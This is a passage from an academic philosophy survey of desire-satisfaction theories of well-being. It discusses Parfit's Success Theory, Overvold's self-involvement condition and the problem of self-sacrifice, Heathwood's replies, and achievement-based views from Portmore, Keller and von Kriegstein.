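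Von Kriegstein (2018) points out in *Scales for Scope* that someone who thinks an artist can benefit from posthumous appreciation will still want to exclude some desires, such as the desire that an even number of years separate one's death from the end of Western civilization. This desire refers to the person's own death, so it is at least as clearly about that person as an artist's wish for strangers to admire a painting. If only the artist's wish counts, "about one's own life" must mean more than referring to oneself.

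### The repackaging objection

Parfit admits that when the Success Theory appeals only to desires about our own lives, "it may be unclear what this excludes." He gives the example of someone who wants a life in which all his desires are satisfied, whatever they are about. If this counts as a desire about his own life, satisfying it depends on satisfying all his other desires, and the Success Theory seems to coincide with the unrestricted theory.

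Lukas raises the same difficulty with a single desire. Suppose that after talking with the stranger, Parfit wants to live in a world where the stranger recovers. This desire is, in form, about Parfit's own life, so the Success Theory seems to imply that satisfying it is good for him. But anyone who thought his original desire for the stranger's recovery irrelevant to his well-being will surely think the same of this one.

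The same rewording works for any desire. Whatever state of affairs p someone wants, he or she could want this instead:

I live in a world in which p.

Someone who wants p to be true could also want to live in a universe where p is true. As long as the person exists, the second desire is satisfied exactly when the first is. For example, someone who wants the number of atoms to be prime could want to live in a universe with a prime number of atoms. If a desire is about one's own life whenever its object includes oneself, counting only desires about one's own life has almost no effect.

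Lukas expects some readers to dismiss the rewording as a verbal trick. He replies that defenders of the Success Theory must explain what "about one's own life" means, and he knows of no plausible explanation. The complaint is partly right about psychology. If Parfit would want the stranger to recover even in a world where Parfit himself had never lived, then he cares about the stranger, and the added words make no difference. But someone could sincerely have the reworded desire. A lover of prime numbers might take pride in belonging to a universe that contains a prime number of atoms, and defenders of the Success Theory have to decide whether this person benefits.

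Parfit answers that such desires are not really about one's own life. He compares them to a Cambridge change, which is any change in the true statements one can make about a thing. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, he really changes. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet on which one more cheek was later cut, but this is merely a Cambridge change. Similarly, the exile might claim that he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well. Parfit thinks a Success Theorist should deny that this desire is about the exile's own life.

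The comparison shows what Parfit wants to exclude but does not provide a test. When the dead exile's child has a breakdown, the exile doesn't really change any more than Confucius does. It only becomes true of him that his mistakes as a parent led to a breakdown. If mere Cambridge changes could never affect well-being, Parfit would have to give up his claim about harm after death. So he needs some further difference between a child's breakdown and a cut on a stranger's cheek.

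### Relations, causes and biographies

The Success Theory could exclude desires about merely relational facts, but it would then lose the cases in which it differs most clearly from Preference-Hedonism. A desire would be about my life only if it concerned what I am like in myself, apart from anything around me. This would exclude the desire to live in a universe with a prime number of atoms, which concerns the rest of the universe. It would also exclude the desire to be a successful parent, since nobody can be a parent without a child, and a husband's desire for his wife's love. Little would remain except desires about one's own mind and body.

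A milder version would exclude only trivial relations. Bykvist's example is the property of living in a world where snow is white, which everyone has, and von Kriegstein's is a desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars. Both seem trivial, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them without also excluding a wife's love.

Bykvist requires that the object of a desire entail that the person exists at some time. He does not think this is enough to make a desire relevant, because the property about snow also meets the requirement. He also sees that whether a desire meets it can depend on how one describes the object. The fact that Sumner's brother recovers entails that Sumner exists at some time, since otherwise the man would not be his brother. If the brother is called Fred, the fact that Fred recovers does not entail this. Bykvist takes Sumner's desire to be about Fred,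 and he leaves open whether a desire that one's brother recover, whoever he is, would count.

The same problem arises for desires about one's children. Wanting Anna to flourish is different from wanting one's daughter to flourish, whoever she is, although few mothers would notice the difference. Many philosophers accept Saul Kripke's view that nobody could have had different biological parents. If they are right, Anna's flourishing entails that her biological mother existed at some time, but not that an adoptive mother did. It would be strange if this difference determined which of two equally devoted mothers could benefit from Anna's flourishing.

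Requiring causal contact seems more promising: a desire would count only if its object affects the person who has it. Lukas calls some objects remote partly because they have no such effect. This requirement excludes the number of atoms, however one words the desire, as long as one distant atom more or less makes no difference to the person. But it also excludes everything that happens to the exile's children, since he never feels any effect of it, and all events after death, because causes do not work backwards.

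We could reverse the direction of influence and count a desire only if the person affects whether its object comes about. The exile's mistakes helped make his son unemployable, so this failure counts, whether it comes before or after the exile's death. A desire about the number of atoms does not count, because nobody can change that number. But this version counts too many desires. Suppose Parfit lent the stranger a pen, and the stranger used it to fill in the form that got him into hospital. Parfit then helped bring about the cure, but it is hard to believe that lending the pen makes the cure benefit him. If the exile's skiing lessons led his daughter to the mountain, the avalanche counts as well, although Parfit thinks it should not.

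The reversed version also excludes some desires that seem to matter. Lukas imagines suspecting that his family's fortune came from corruption and slave labour. He would care a great deal whether his ancestors were honest, and he thinks his life would be better for him if they were. But he cannot influence what they did before he was born.

A desire might instead be about someone's life if its object belongs in that person's biography. Lukas appeals to what a thorough biographer would include when he distinguishes a life from the person who lives it. This test works fairly well for desires about one's children. A biography of the exile would be incomplete without an account of what became of his children, and biographies of authors often describe how readers received their books after they died. But a biographer would report the avalanche too, so the test does not capture the distinction Parfit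 wanted. That result will still be welcome to anyone who thinks that losing a child is bad for the exile even if he never learns of it.

Whether the number of atoms belongs in someone's biography depends on how much the biographer includes. Lukas counts every satisfied desire as part of a life, so on his view the number belongs in the biography of anyone who cared about it. A more selective biographer would leave it out as unimportant. However, an event can be important in a biography without affecting well-being. A politician's biographer has to describe the war the politician started, even if it made the politician's life neither better nor worse. If "important" means important to how well the person's life went, we need to know what affects well-being before we can apply the test.

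### Desires the restriction still gets wrong

A clear definition of "about one's own life" might still leave out desires that matter. Heathwood's example is the desire that one's favourite team win. For many people, this desire is as strong and as important to their identity as many desires about their own lives, and a win seems to be a good thing in their lives. The Success Theory implies that satisfying this desire does them no good. Heathwood notes that a hedonist would count the pleasure fans take in a victory, and he thinks a desire theorist should count the satisfied desire too.

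The example is persuasive partly because fans usually know the result and enjoy it. A Success Theorist can count a fan's desire to enjoy the season, which is about the fan's own life. As with the two letters about a stranger's recovery, a better test compares two equally delighted fans, one whose team won and one who read a false report of a win. The misinformed fan is less obviously worse off, though someone whose life revolves around the team might think so.

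Forrester adds that any account of "about one's own life" will leave some desires on the borderline, and a Success Theorist has to say how satisfying them affects well-being. A lifelong supporter's desire that their team win may be one of these. The theorist could give such desires partial weight, so that, for example, a victory wanted with an intensity of 6 is worth 3. This would require a measure of how far a desire is about the person's own life, as well as how strong it is, and none of the proposals about relations, causes or biographies provides one.

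Dale Dorsey, quoted by von Kriegstein, has raised a more general doubt about using the objects of desires to restrict which ones count toward well-being. Two people might both want to spend their lives travelling to the world's poorest villages to help vaccinate children. One sees this as a lifelong goal on which the success of her life depends, while the other sees it as a sacrifice she wants to make for moral reasons. Their desires have the same object, so the object cannot explain why satisfying the desire seems good for only the first person.

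One could reply that the two people want different things, because one wants to take part herself and the other wants only that the children get their vaccines. Von Kriegstein takes this reply seriously but doubts that it will work in every case. It does not help with the desire to do one's duty at great personal sacrifice, because nobody else can do one's duty in one's place. That desire is plainly about one's own life, so under the Success Theory, satisfying it benefits the person however much they give up.

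## Self-sacrifice and Overvold's self-involvement condition

Parfit restricted the desire theory because a stranger's recovery did not seem to benefit him. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, reached a more precise restriction by asking how anyone could sacrifice their own good if the theory were true. He criticized the view that a person's interest lies in whatever they would most want to do, all things considered, with complete information. Richard Brandt had defended such a view in 1972. This view counts a desire for someone else's happiness in the same way as a desire for a good meal, and when the two conflict, the person's informed preference determines which act is best for them.

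### The argument from self-sacrifice

On Overvold's account, an act of self-sacrifice is voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest. The agent knows that another available act would be better for him and passes it up. People usually speak of self-sacrifice only when the loss is great, but Overvold sets this aside because his argument works for a loss of any size:

1. If an act is voluntary, it is what the agent most wants to do.
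2. If the act is also informed, it is what the agent most wants to do in the light of the facts.
3. Whatever an agent most wants to do in the light of the facts is most in the agent's interest.
4. So every voluntary and informed act is most in the agent's interest.
5. An act of self-sacrifice would have to be voluntary, informed and against the agent's interest.
6. So self-sacrifice is impossible.

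Overvold thinks self-sacrifice is plainly possible, so he rejects the third premise. Someone might instead reject the first, arguing that people sometimes act from a sense of duty and not because they want to. Overvold replies that he uses "want" for any motive, so in this sense a person who acts from duty wants to do his duty.

Overvold's main example, which Heathwood (2011) quotes and expands in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, is a father who wants more than anything else for his four sons to attend an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After considering his options carefully, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The insurance pays, and all four sons finish college and lead happy lives. If the best outcome for the father is the one he most wanted on reflection, he gave up nothing on balance, even though almost everyone would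 say that he gave up the rest of his life.

Other philosophers have made the same complaint. Heathwood quotes Amartya Sen, who in 1977 accused the desire theory of "definitional egoism". Psychological egoism, the view that everyone seeks only their own good, is usually a claim about human nature that we can test against what people do. Sen's charge is that the desire theory makes egoism true by definition, so that no act of generosity could count as evidence against it.

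### The condition

Overvold considers two ways to make room for self-sacrifice. The first is to return to hedonism and define a sacrifice as a voluntary act that the agent correctly believes will bring him less pleasure than he could have had. He rejects this because knowledge, power and achievement also seem to make people better off. The second, which he prefers, is to count only some of the agent's desires. A desire counts only if it meets this condition:

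The wanted thing obtains at a time *t* only if the person exists at *t*, and this is so as a matter of logic.

An act is then in someone's interest if and only if it is the act they would most want to perform if they were fully aware of what each alternative involved and were moved only by rational desires that meet the self-involvement condition.

The time *t* is when the wanted thing obtains, not when the person wants it. A desire to run a marathon next June counts, because nobody can run a marathon in June without existing then. The father's desire that his sons attend college doesn't count, because they can attend after he is dead. His remaining desires, such as to go on living, to enjoy his work and to see his sons grow older, favour staying alive, so his death is against his interest even though it is what he most wants overall. Overvold can therefore call his death a sacrifice and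 explain it by the father's love for his sons.

Overvold argues that we don't need a causal condition, on which a desire counts if the wanted thing affects the person. If something outside a person's life affects his well-being, it does so by contributing to his happiness, success or misery. He will also have desires about those effects, and they meet the logical condition. Suppose the father had lived and his sons' degrees had enabled them to support him in old age. His desire to be comfortable at 80 would count, and it would cover all the benefit he got from the degrees. A causal condition would also count his desire for the degrees themselves, but whether that desire counted would depend on the job market.

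This argument explains why we don't need to count the degrees if only their effects matter, but it doesn't show that only their effects matter. Overvold says that things that can obtain whether or not the agent exists appear logically irrelevant to the agent's interest, but a desire theorist who thinks that a parent gains from her children's success will deny that.

### Results for the test cases

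On the five test cases, the condition gives the following results.

| Case | What the person wants | Can it obtain when the person does not exist? | Does the desire count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's cure | That the stranger recover | Yes | No |
| The number of atoms | That the number be prime | Yes | No |
| One's children flourishing | That her children's lives go well | Yes | No |
| An author's books being read | That readers read his books | Yes | No |
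| Doing one's duty at great cost | That he do his duty | No | Yes |

Critics of the unrestricted theory want the first two results, but the last is the opposite of what Overvold needs. The result for children depends on which time the condition specifies. If a woman's daughter is flourishing in 2090, it follows that the woman existed at some time, but not that she exists in 2090.

Spouses are different, because a woman's husband can be happy at *t* only if she exists at *t*. Otherwise he would be a widower and not her husband. Her desire that her husband be happy therefore meets the condition, even though it may be entirely unselfish. Sobel, in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (1998), reports that Overvold considered this criticism and added a second clause in 1982. It requires that the person have the desire because of her own essential involvement in what she wants. The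 woman's desire fails this clause if she wants her husband to be happy for his sake, but meets it if she wants to witness his happiness or be its cause.

Many people want someone else to be happy and also want to share in that happiness. Sobel describes how a defender of Overvold could divide such a desire, following Thomas Carson's suggestion that we subtract the part that concerns only the other person. Suppose a woman wants her husband to be happy with an intensity of 9 even if she has no part in it, and wants to share in his happiness with an intensity of 12. On this proposal, only the difference, 3, counts toward her well-being. If she would want his happiness just as much without having any part in it, the difference is zero. She would still gain from enjoying his company, but his happiness itself would not benefit her, however much she wanted it.

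### What the condition wrongly excludes

One of von Kriegstein's examples against Overvold is an author who wants readers to appreciate her books. They might do so during her lifetime or after her death. Even people who doubt that the dead can benefit usually think that she benefits if it happens while she is alive. Overvold's condition excludes the desire in both cases, because readers' appreciating her books does not entail that she is alive.

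Von Kriegstein suggests on Overvold's behalf that the author may really have two desires, one that people appreciate her books during her lifetime and another that they do so after her death. The first meets the condition. Von Kriegstein finds this division somewhat artificial, and it also makes the condition admit desires it is meant to exclude. If we can divide the author's desire, we can also divide Parfit's into a desire that the stranger recover during Parfit's lifetime and a desire that he recover later. The stranger can recover during Parfit's lifetime only while Parfit exists, so the first desire meets the condition and the cure benefits Parfit.

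Overvold's 1982 clause about reasons might separate the two cases, because the author cares that the books are hers, while Parfit would want the stranger to recover whether or not he himself was alive to see it. If so, the requirement of existence at *t* does not help distinguish them.

The same problem affects the deceived businessman, the example that made the desire theory attractive. He wanted his community's respect. People often respect the dead, so his neighbours could respect him after he no longer existed, and his desire fails the condition as it stands. To count his loss, Overvold would have to say that the man wanted respect during his lifetime, but dividing the desire in this way also makes the desire about the stranger count again.

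Sobel adds the goal of having one's estate managed well after one's death. This desire can't be divided, because it concerns only a time when the person is dead. Whether this is a fault depends on whether events after a person's death can benefit them.

### What the condition wrongly admits

Trivial desires that mention oneself meet the condition. Von Kriegstein's example is the desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars, which can be satisfied only if the person who has it exists. Bykvist objects that Overvold treats the condition as sufficient for a desire to count toward well-being, when it might only be necessary.

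The 1982 clause handles most cases of wanting an even number of stars, because most people who wanted this would want it for the sake of the number. It works less well for generous desires that involve oneself. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, gives the example of wanting to help a friend learn to ride a bicycle. The helper is part of what is desired, so a test based only on the desire's content counts it as wholly self-regarding. If he helps by buying the bicycle at considerable cost to himself, it is hard to believe that satisfying this desire does him as much good as satisfying an equally strong desire for something of his own.

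Duty is a more serious problem. Sobel points out that wanting to do one's duty or keep one's promises involves oneself in a way that wanting the world to be better does not. Someone who refuses to kill one person, even to prevent several other killings, wants it to be true that *he* does not kill, rather than that fewer killings occur. His own involvement is essential to what he wants and is the reason he wants it, so the desire seems to meet the 1982 clause too. Yet most people regard such principles as moral limits on what we may do, not as ways of looking after ourselves.

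Suppose a nurse has promised to stay with her patients during an epidemic. She wants to keep the promise with an intensity of 9 and to protect her health with an intensity of 7. Both desires meet the condition, since she must exist to keep her promise and to be healthy. If only these desires moved her, she would still most want to stay. On Overvold's theory, staying is therefore in her interest even if it ruins her health, and she has sacrificed nothing. The condition allows for sacrifices made out of love but not for many made out of duty. Overvold can't reply that she is acting from duty and not from desire, because he uses "want" broadly enough to count a sense of duty as a desire.

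An obvious repair is to exclude moral desires as well. Sobel considers the simpler view that only moral desires fail to count, and argues that it lets in too many desires. If he came to want the greatest possible well-being for everyone named David, his desire would be neither moral nor directly relevant to his own well-being. People also care about the success of their country, religion or department beyond any benefit to themselves. Overvold's condition excludes these desires, so the two restrictions together would handle more cases than either alone. But they would still exclude the author's desire for readers, and they would require a way to tell moral desires from others, which Sobel doubts we always have. An ordinary moral upbringing teaches people to base their self-respect partly on acting well. The satisfaction they get from this depends on moral concern for others, but it also seems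 to be good for them.

### Bykvist's amendment

Bykvist requires that the wanted thing entail that the person exists at some time or other, which is Overvold's condition without the time *t*. This lets him count his wishes about his burial and his organs, since nobody can be buried without having existed. The author's desire that readers enjoy her books also counts, even if she died long before they read them, because she must have existed to write them.

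Von Kriegstein notices that Bykvist's amendment, which removes the time from Overvold's condition, readmits the father's desire that his sons attend college. His sons cannot attend college unless he existed at some time, because otherwise they would not be his sons. Overvold introduced the condition to exclude this desire, and the reference to time was the part that excluded it.

The result depends partly on what the father wants. If he wants four particular young men to attend college, as Sumner wants Fred to recover, their attending entails that he existed only if nobody could have had a different biological father. But he probably also wants to provide for them himself. If *his* insurance pays their fees, it follows that he existed, even if people could have had different biological fathers.

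Bykvist regards the condition as necessary but not sufficient, so he could still exclude the father's desire for some further reason, though the amended condition doesn't provide one. If the desire does count, and if the best act for the father is still whatever he most wants when he considers all his relevant desires, then his death is again in his interest and Overvold's original problem returns.

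### How Brandt and Hooker responded

Brandt, whose theory Overvold was criticizing, accepted Overvold's argument more readily than his condition. According to Sobel, Brandt discussed Overvold's proposal in a 1979 book, found it inadequate and admitted that he had no satisfactory way of his own to separate moral from non-moral goods. In a 1982 passage that Heathwood quotes, Brandt credited Overvold with showing that we can distinguish self-interest from self-sacrifice only if satisfying some of a person's desires does not contribute to their well-being.

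When Brandt returned to the subject in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), he called it counterintuitive to require that people be alive when their desires are satisfied. He no longer tried to repair the desire-satisfaction theory and instead rejected it entirely. One of his reasons was that we don't think an event is worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it happens. Another was that the theory has no sensible account of what is good for people whose desires change. Neither reason concerns self-sacrifice, so the theory would still face both objections even if it perfectly restricted which desires count.

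Brad Hooker, who wrote *Mark Overvold's Contribution to Philosophy*, also accepted the argument. Heathwood notes that Hooker cites it with approval in a 1996 essay on whether moral virtue benefits the agent. But a paragraph later, Hooker alludes to something like the solution Heathwood went on to develop, which requires no restriction on desires.

### Heathwood's reply

Mariqueo-Russell finds four assumptions behind Overvold's argument:

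- Every desire counts toward well-being.
- Only desires motivate altruistic acts.
- Satisfying one's strongest present desires is always best for one's well-being.
- Desires always motivate in proportion to their strength.

Giving up any one of them would block the argument. Overvold gives up the first, while Heathwood keeps it and rejects the third.

Heathwood starts from the principle, which Overvold also needs, that an act is a self-sacrifice only if some alternative would have given the agent a better life overall. If a man would feel so guilty about not giving to charity that he is better off giving, his gift is not a real sacrifice, however large it is, though we can still praise his generosity.

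Heathwood then points out that Overvold's argument is about the whole-life version of the desire theory, on which the best life for a person is the one they most want to lead. Overvold's own restricted theory also ranks lives by what the person wants when choosing. On the adding version, a person's present preference between lives gets no special weight, because desires they would have later count as much as equally strong ones they have now.

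Heathwood gives the father two possible lives. In one he dies and his sons go to college. In the other he lives, can't pay for college and feels guilty about it from time to time, but he gets over it and has a long and satisfying life. His sons lead decent though less rewarding lives. He knows all this, imagines both lives vividly, and prefers to die. The comparison might be as follows, with invented numbers for everything from his decision onwards.

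| The father's desires | He dies | He lives |
|---|---|---|
| That his sons attend college | +10 | −10 |
| Desires that his approaching death frustrates | −5 | 0 |
| To be free of guilt | 0 | −6 |
| Everything else he will want and get | 0 | +60 |
| Total | +5 | +44 |

The long life is better for him by 39 points, so on this theory he makes a sacrifice by choosing the short one, even though his desire about his sons counts at full strength. The longer life may not contain this much satisfaction, but Heathwood only needs to show that it can.

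Heathwood argues that a person can knowingly prefer the life with less satisfaction, because knowing about a future desire is different from being moved by it. A man can know vividly that seeing the dentist would satisfy more of his desires in the long run and still prefer not to go. This is Heathwood's reply to an opponent who might doubt that anything could attract someone to a life that satisfies less of what they want.

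He may be irrational, but Heathwood also gives an example in which the preference is admirable. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In the first, she enjoys a decadent life and does not mind that everyone else is miserable. In the second, she hates her life of toil and does not care that everyone else flourishes. The first life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because she cares about other people now. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that someone can prefer a life with less desire satisfaction in total.

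Heathwood denies that he has adopted the adding version merely to escape Overvold's argument. He points out that many standard statements of the desire theory fit this version at least as well as the alternative, and that the alternative has a defect unrelated to sacrifice. People change their minds about which life they would prefer, so if the value of a whole life depended on that preference, the same life could be good overall relative to one year and bad overall relative to another. Heathwood compares this to asking how long a life was relative to a certain time. The total satisfaction in a whole life doesn't vary in this way.

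One attraction of the desire theory is that it ties a person's good to what he cares about, and a theory that looks beyond the father's present preferences may seem to lose that tie. Heathwood replies that the desires the father would have if he lived longer would also be his own. It would be strange to require that a person's good always appeal to him now, since some people cannot bring themselves to care about their own future.

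### Alice's Friday night

The father loses decades of satisfied desires. Heathwood considers a harder case in which any loss would have to occur at the time of the act. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but decides to help at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. The rest of her life will be the same either way. She stays all evening, so she presumably wants to be there more than she wants to go dancing. The adding version then seems to imply that she gets more satisfaction at the soup kitchen and makes no sacrifice.

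According to Heathwood, we should measure how well Alice would have done at the disco by the desires she would have had there, not by those she has at the soup kitchen. Once she was dancing, she would probably have wanted to hear that song and to dance with that partner, and her desire to be at the soup kitchen would have faded. Suppose that at the soup kitchen she wants to be there with an intensity of 6 and to be at the disco with an intensity of 5, but that at the disco those intensities would have been 2 and 9. Her evening at the soup kitchen is worth 6 − 5 = 1, and the disco would have been worth 9 − 2 = 7, so she gave up 6 points of well-being.

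In a variant of the example, going to the disco would not have changed Alice's desires. The soup kitchen is still worth 1, but the disco would now have been worth 5 − 6 = −1, because she would have spent the night wishing she were somewhere else. The theory therefore implies that Alice makes no sacrifice in this case. Heathwood thinks this is no longer hard to accept, since it isn't clear that she would have had a better night dancing. She acted to help other people, but that doesn't show that she made herself worse off.

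Mariqueo-Russell accepts the adding version but thinks Heathwood's account misdescribes some sacrifices. His example is a volunteer who spends a sunny day doing the dull but important work of handing out leaflets about air pollution when she could be in the park. As she does it, she feels that she is frustrating stronger desires than she is satisfying. Heathwood's treatment of Alice may explain why the volunteer would have had a better day in the park. It doesn't explain her sense of acting against what she wants more, because Heathwood's reply assumes that people always do what they most want.

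Mariqueo-Russell therefore gives up the fourth assumption as well. On his view, a weaker desire sometimes moves us more than a stronger one. If the volunteer's desire to help has an intensity of 4 and her desire to be in the park has an intensity of 7, she can still hand out leaflets, and she is worse off on balance for doing so. This fits how such days feel, but it makes the strength of a desire harder to measure, because we can no longer infer it from what people choose.

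One could instead reject the second assumption and hold that the volunteer's belief that she ought to help moves her without any desire. Heathwood and Mariqueo-Russell both avoid relying on this view because it would make the desire theory depend on a disputed theory of motivation. Mariqueo-Russell adds that it would not help with someone who gives up his life for a person he loves, even against his moral beliefs. Love explains that act more naturally than duty does.

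### What remains of Overvold's case

Overvold's argument succeeds against theories on which the best life for a person is the one that person most prefers. It fails against the adding version, as does the conclusion Brandt drew from it in 1982. Self-sacrifice requires only that the agent lose more than he gains, so satisfying the altruistic desire can still benefit him. The nurse can gain 9 points by keeping her promise and still be much worse off, because her ruined health frustrates her desires for years. The unrestricted adding theory therefore handles her sacrifice better than Overvold's condition does.

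It is less convincing when the agent has little left to lose. Suppose the father is dying and can expect only 8 points from his remaining month, instead of 60 from several decades. His total if he lives is now 8 − 10 − 6 = −8, compared with +5 if he dies for his sons, so dying is better for him. Some people will accept this, as von Kriegstein does for a father with few projects or pleasures ahead of him.

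The result is harder to accept if we replace his sons with a stranger. A dying man talks once with a fellow patient, strongly wants him to recover, and gives him the last dose of a medicine they both need. The man dies that night, and the stranger recovers the next day. If the man's desire for the stranger's recovery is strong enough, the adding theory implies that he was better off giving the medicine away than living another month. Many people would call this a sacrifice, though a small one. To agree with them, a desire theorist has to deny that the stranger's recovery benefits the man. Parfit's original example already provides the same reason to deny this.

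## Aims, projects and effort

Parfit only hoped that the stranger would be cured, whereas the dying man who gives his medicine to a fellow patient helps to bring about a cure. Some philosophers think this difference determines which desires count. On their view, a distant event can make a person's life go better if the person is trying to achieve it.

Griffin suggested this after discussing the stranger on the train. In a passage Lukas quotes, Griffin compares his desire that the stranger succeed with his desire that his own children prosper. He wants both, but the stranger's success never becomes one of his aims, whereas his children's prospering is one of his central ends, "on the achievement of which the success of my life will turn."

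Counting only desires that are a person's aims avoids some difficulties of the Success Theory and of Overvold's condition. The desire need not be about the person's own life, and the person need not be alive when the wanted thing happens, so a parent can benefit if her children flourish after her death, and an author can benefit from readers he never hears of. This restriction also avoids the Success Theory's problem with rewording, since nobody can set out to make the number of atoms prime, however they word the wish.

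### What makes something an aim

Lukas shows that how strongly a person wants something, though the simplest test, does not pick out their central ends. He intensely wants to keep his job, and he also intensely wants the earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days. Keeping his job is one of his central ends, but the earth's orbit isn't an end of his at all, because he does not hope to achieve anything by it. He finds it more promising to say that a central end is something a person intensely wants and acts to bring about.

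Portmore (2007) draws nearly the same distinction in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*. To have a goal, and not merely a desire, a person must intend to bring something about through their own efforts. So people can't have a goal unless they believe they can do something towards it. For example, Portmore might want to have an immortal soul, but he can't make having one his goal.

This definition seems to exclude too much in an example Lukas quotes from Thomas Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon thinks that if someone wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, satisfying this desire would not normally contribute to their well-being. But it might if the person were an astronomer who had devoted her life to a theory that the star's composition would confirm or refute.

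The astronomer cannot change what the star is made of, but her aim is to develop a correct theory, and the star's composition determines whether she succeeds. So a view based on aims should count a distant fact when someone's success depends on it, even if nobody could bring that fact about. The same would hold for a cosmologist who had spent her career on a theory implying that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. It is easier to believe that this number affects her well-being than that it affects the well-being of someone who merely likes prime numbers.

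### Whether the goal must be worthwhile

Scanlon counts only rational aims. Keller (2004) rejects this restriction and defends what he calls the Unrestricted View, on which achieving a goal makes a person better off in one respect even if the goal is irrational, immoral or self-destructive.

Keller claims only that achieving an aim makes a person better off in one respect, which makes his view easier to accept. Suppose a man decides, for no reason he could defend, to cross a salt desert barefoot, and he ruins his feet doing it. On Keller's view, he gains something by reaching the other side, but the injury can still leave him much worse off overall. On Scanlon's view, reaching the other side benefits him only if his aim was rational.

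The dispute over whether only rational goals count matters for the case of the man who counts blades of grass, but it doesn't help with the case of the stranger, whose cure is plainly worth wanting. On these views, if the cure does not benefit Parfit, that is because he never made it his aim. Portmore leaves the dispute open because his arguments work equally well either way.

### Whether one's own effort must bring about the result

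Portmore uses "Achievement View" for the claim that achieving a goal can contribute to well-being beyond both what the person would have gained from getting the same result by luck and what the person gains from trying. In his example, a man starts a company to become rich. The company goes bankrupt, but then an uncle unexpectedly dies and leaves him millions. The man now has what he was working for, and he can enjoy it as much as if he had earned it, but he hasn't achieved his goal, because his own efforts didn't help bring about the result.

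An accident can also do a great deal of good without being an achievement. Alexander Fleming discovered the antibacterial properties of a mould because he had failed to protect his bacterial cultures from contamination. Portmore classifies the discovery as a windfall, despite the enormous difference it made to the world.

Von Kriegstein disagrees that a person's own efforts must succeed. He thinks that if someone is committed to bringing something about, its happening benefits them even if nothing they did contributed to it. Suppose a researcher works for thirty years on a cure, and another laboratory finds one by a different method. On the Achievement View, she has not achieved her goal, so the cure gives her none of the benefit of achievement. On von Kriegstein's view, it benefits her as much as if she had found it herself, apart from any difference in how pleased she is.

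The more plausible verdict seems to depend on what she was trying to do. If she wanted patients to recover and didn't care who cured them, the other laboratory has given her what she worked for. If she wanted to find the cure herself, it has made her goal impossible. The same question arises when an assistant does the work that produces a person's success.

### How much effort and sacrifice add

People who think achievement is good for us need to explain why some achievements are better for us than others. Portmore imagines three people who want the same result equally strongly. Abe believes, with good reason, that his only chance of getting it is to press a button on his television remote once this evening. Bert believes, with equally good reason, that he must press his button for an hour a day for a year. Carl is in Bert's position, except that his button takes twice as much pressure and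 gives him twice as many minor aches. All three do what they think they must. Portmore judges that success would benefit Carl the most and Abe the least, because Carl has invested the most. He admits that not everyone will agree.

Keller measures investment by productive effort, which is effort that helps to achieve the goal. Portmore objects that if effort itself increased the benefit, we would have reason to choose laborious goals. If the complete works of Hemingway and Tolstoy were equally long and equally rewarding, but Hemingway's filled more volumes, a reader who could borrow only five books at a time would need more trips to the library to finish Hemingway. Keller's principle would make Hemingway the better choice for that reason, which is hard to believe. Keller accepts the general implication that, in this respect, the best goals are those that a person will achieve with the greatest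 effort.

Portmore thinks we should measure investment by what a person gives up. He describes two athletes, Fred and Greg, who train equally hard for the Olympics. Fred loves training and would rather do it than anything else. Greg hates it, misses his wife and child, and trains only because he has a real chance of a medal. If they fail, Greg's sacrifices will have been in vain, but Fred will have lost nothing by training. Greg therefore seems to have more at stake, despite their equal effort.

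This leads Portmore to what he calls the Not-for-Naught View, on which people benefit when their sacrifices turn out to have been worth making by their own standards. He holds that this benefit can at most make up for the sacrifice. Otherwise, people would have reason to make sacrifices merely to redeem them.

The limit helps with the dying man who gives away his medicine. Suppose the month he gives up would have been worth 5 points to him. The stranger's recovery benefits him by redeeming his sacrifice, but redemption can restore at most 5 points, whereas the unrestricted adding theory has no such limit. Portmore's view still leaves a difficulty. If the recovery restored all 5 points, the man would have lost nothing and his gift would not have been a sacrifice. Anyone who wants to call it a sacrifice has to say that the recovery redeems only part of what he gave up, and deny that achieving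 his goal benefits him further. Portmore allows this further benefit but does not require it.

Portmore also holds that events a person never learns about can leave her sacrifices unredeemed. In one example, Dr. Smith neglects her family and her career for years to work secretly on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds one but collapses on her way to publish it, and the man who finds her destroys the only records because he objects to her use of fetal stem cells. She dies a few days later. Portmore considers this a terrible misfortune for her despite her great discovery, because her goal was to cure people, and so whether her sacrifices were in vain depends on what happens to patients she will never meet.

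### Commitment and pleasure as matters of degree

The accounts of achievement already allow benefits of different sizes, and von Kriegstein bases his solution to the scope problem on this idea. He points out that every desire theorist needs some way to measure how much each satisfied desire contributes to well-being. With the right measure, irrelevant desires would score zero, so we would not need a separate rule to exclude them. He was responding to decades of failed attempts to find such a rule, and Barrett (2025) agrees that no particular way of narrowing the range of desires has had much success.

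Von Kriegstein applies his theory to all pro-attitudes, a term for favourable attitudes of any kind, including wanting, hoping and being pleased. He divides them according to whether the person believes that the thing in question already obtains. If the person does not believe this, he calls the attitude a desire. If the person does, he calls it taking pleasure. He then uses a different scale for each:

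- The satisfaction of a desire contributes to well-being to the degree that the person is committed to bringing about what he or she wants.
- Taking pleasure in something that really obtains contributes to well-being to the degree that it has hedonic tone, which is how pleasant it feels.

He uses "commitment" to mean either acting to bring about what one wants or resolving to do so. Idle wishes are at the bottom of the scale, and goals that people work hard for are at the top. Someone who believes that something is already the case can't be committed to bringing it about, so only one of the scales applies to an attitude at any time.

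Some philosophers doubt that pleasures have any feeling in common, since listening to a symphony feels nothing like eating ice cream. Von Kriegstein borrows a comparison from Kagan. A violin and a drum sound different, but each can be louder or quieter, and very different experiences can likewise be more or less pleasant. He thinks this applies to thoughts as well as sensations. He ranks eating a fresh mango highest, followed by thinking about Germany's victory in the 2014 World Cup, eating chocolate, and thinking about the recent rise in life expectancy. Yet he would still choose longer lives over a football victory. So his scales measure how much getting something benefits a person, not how strongly that person prefers it.

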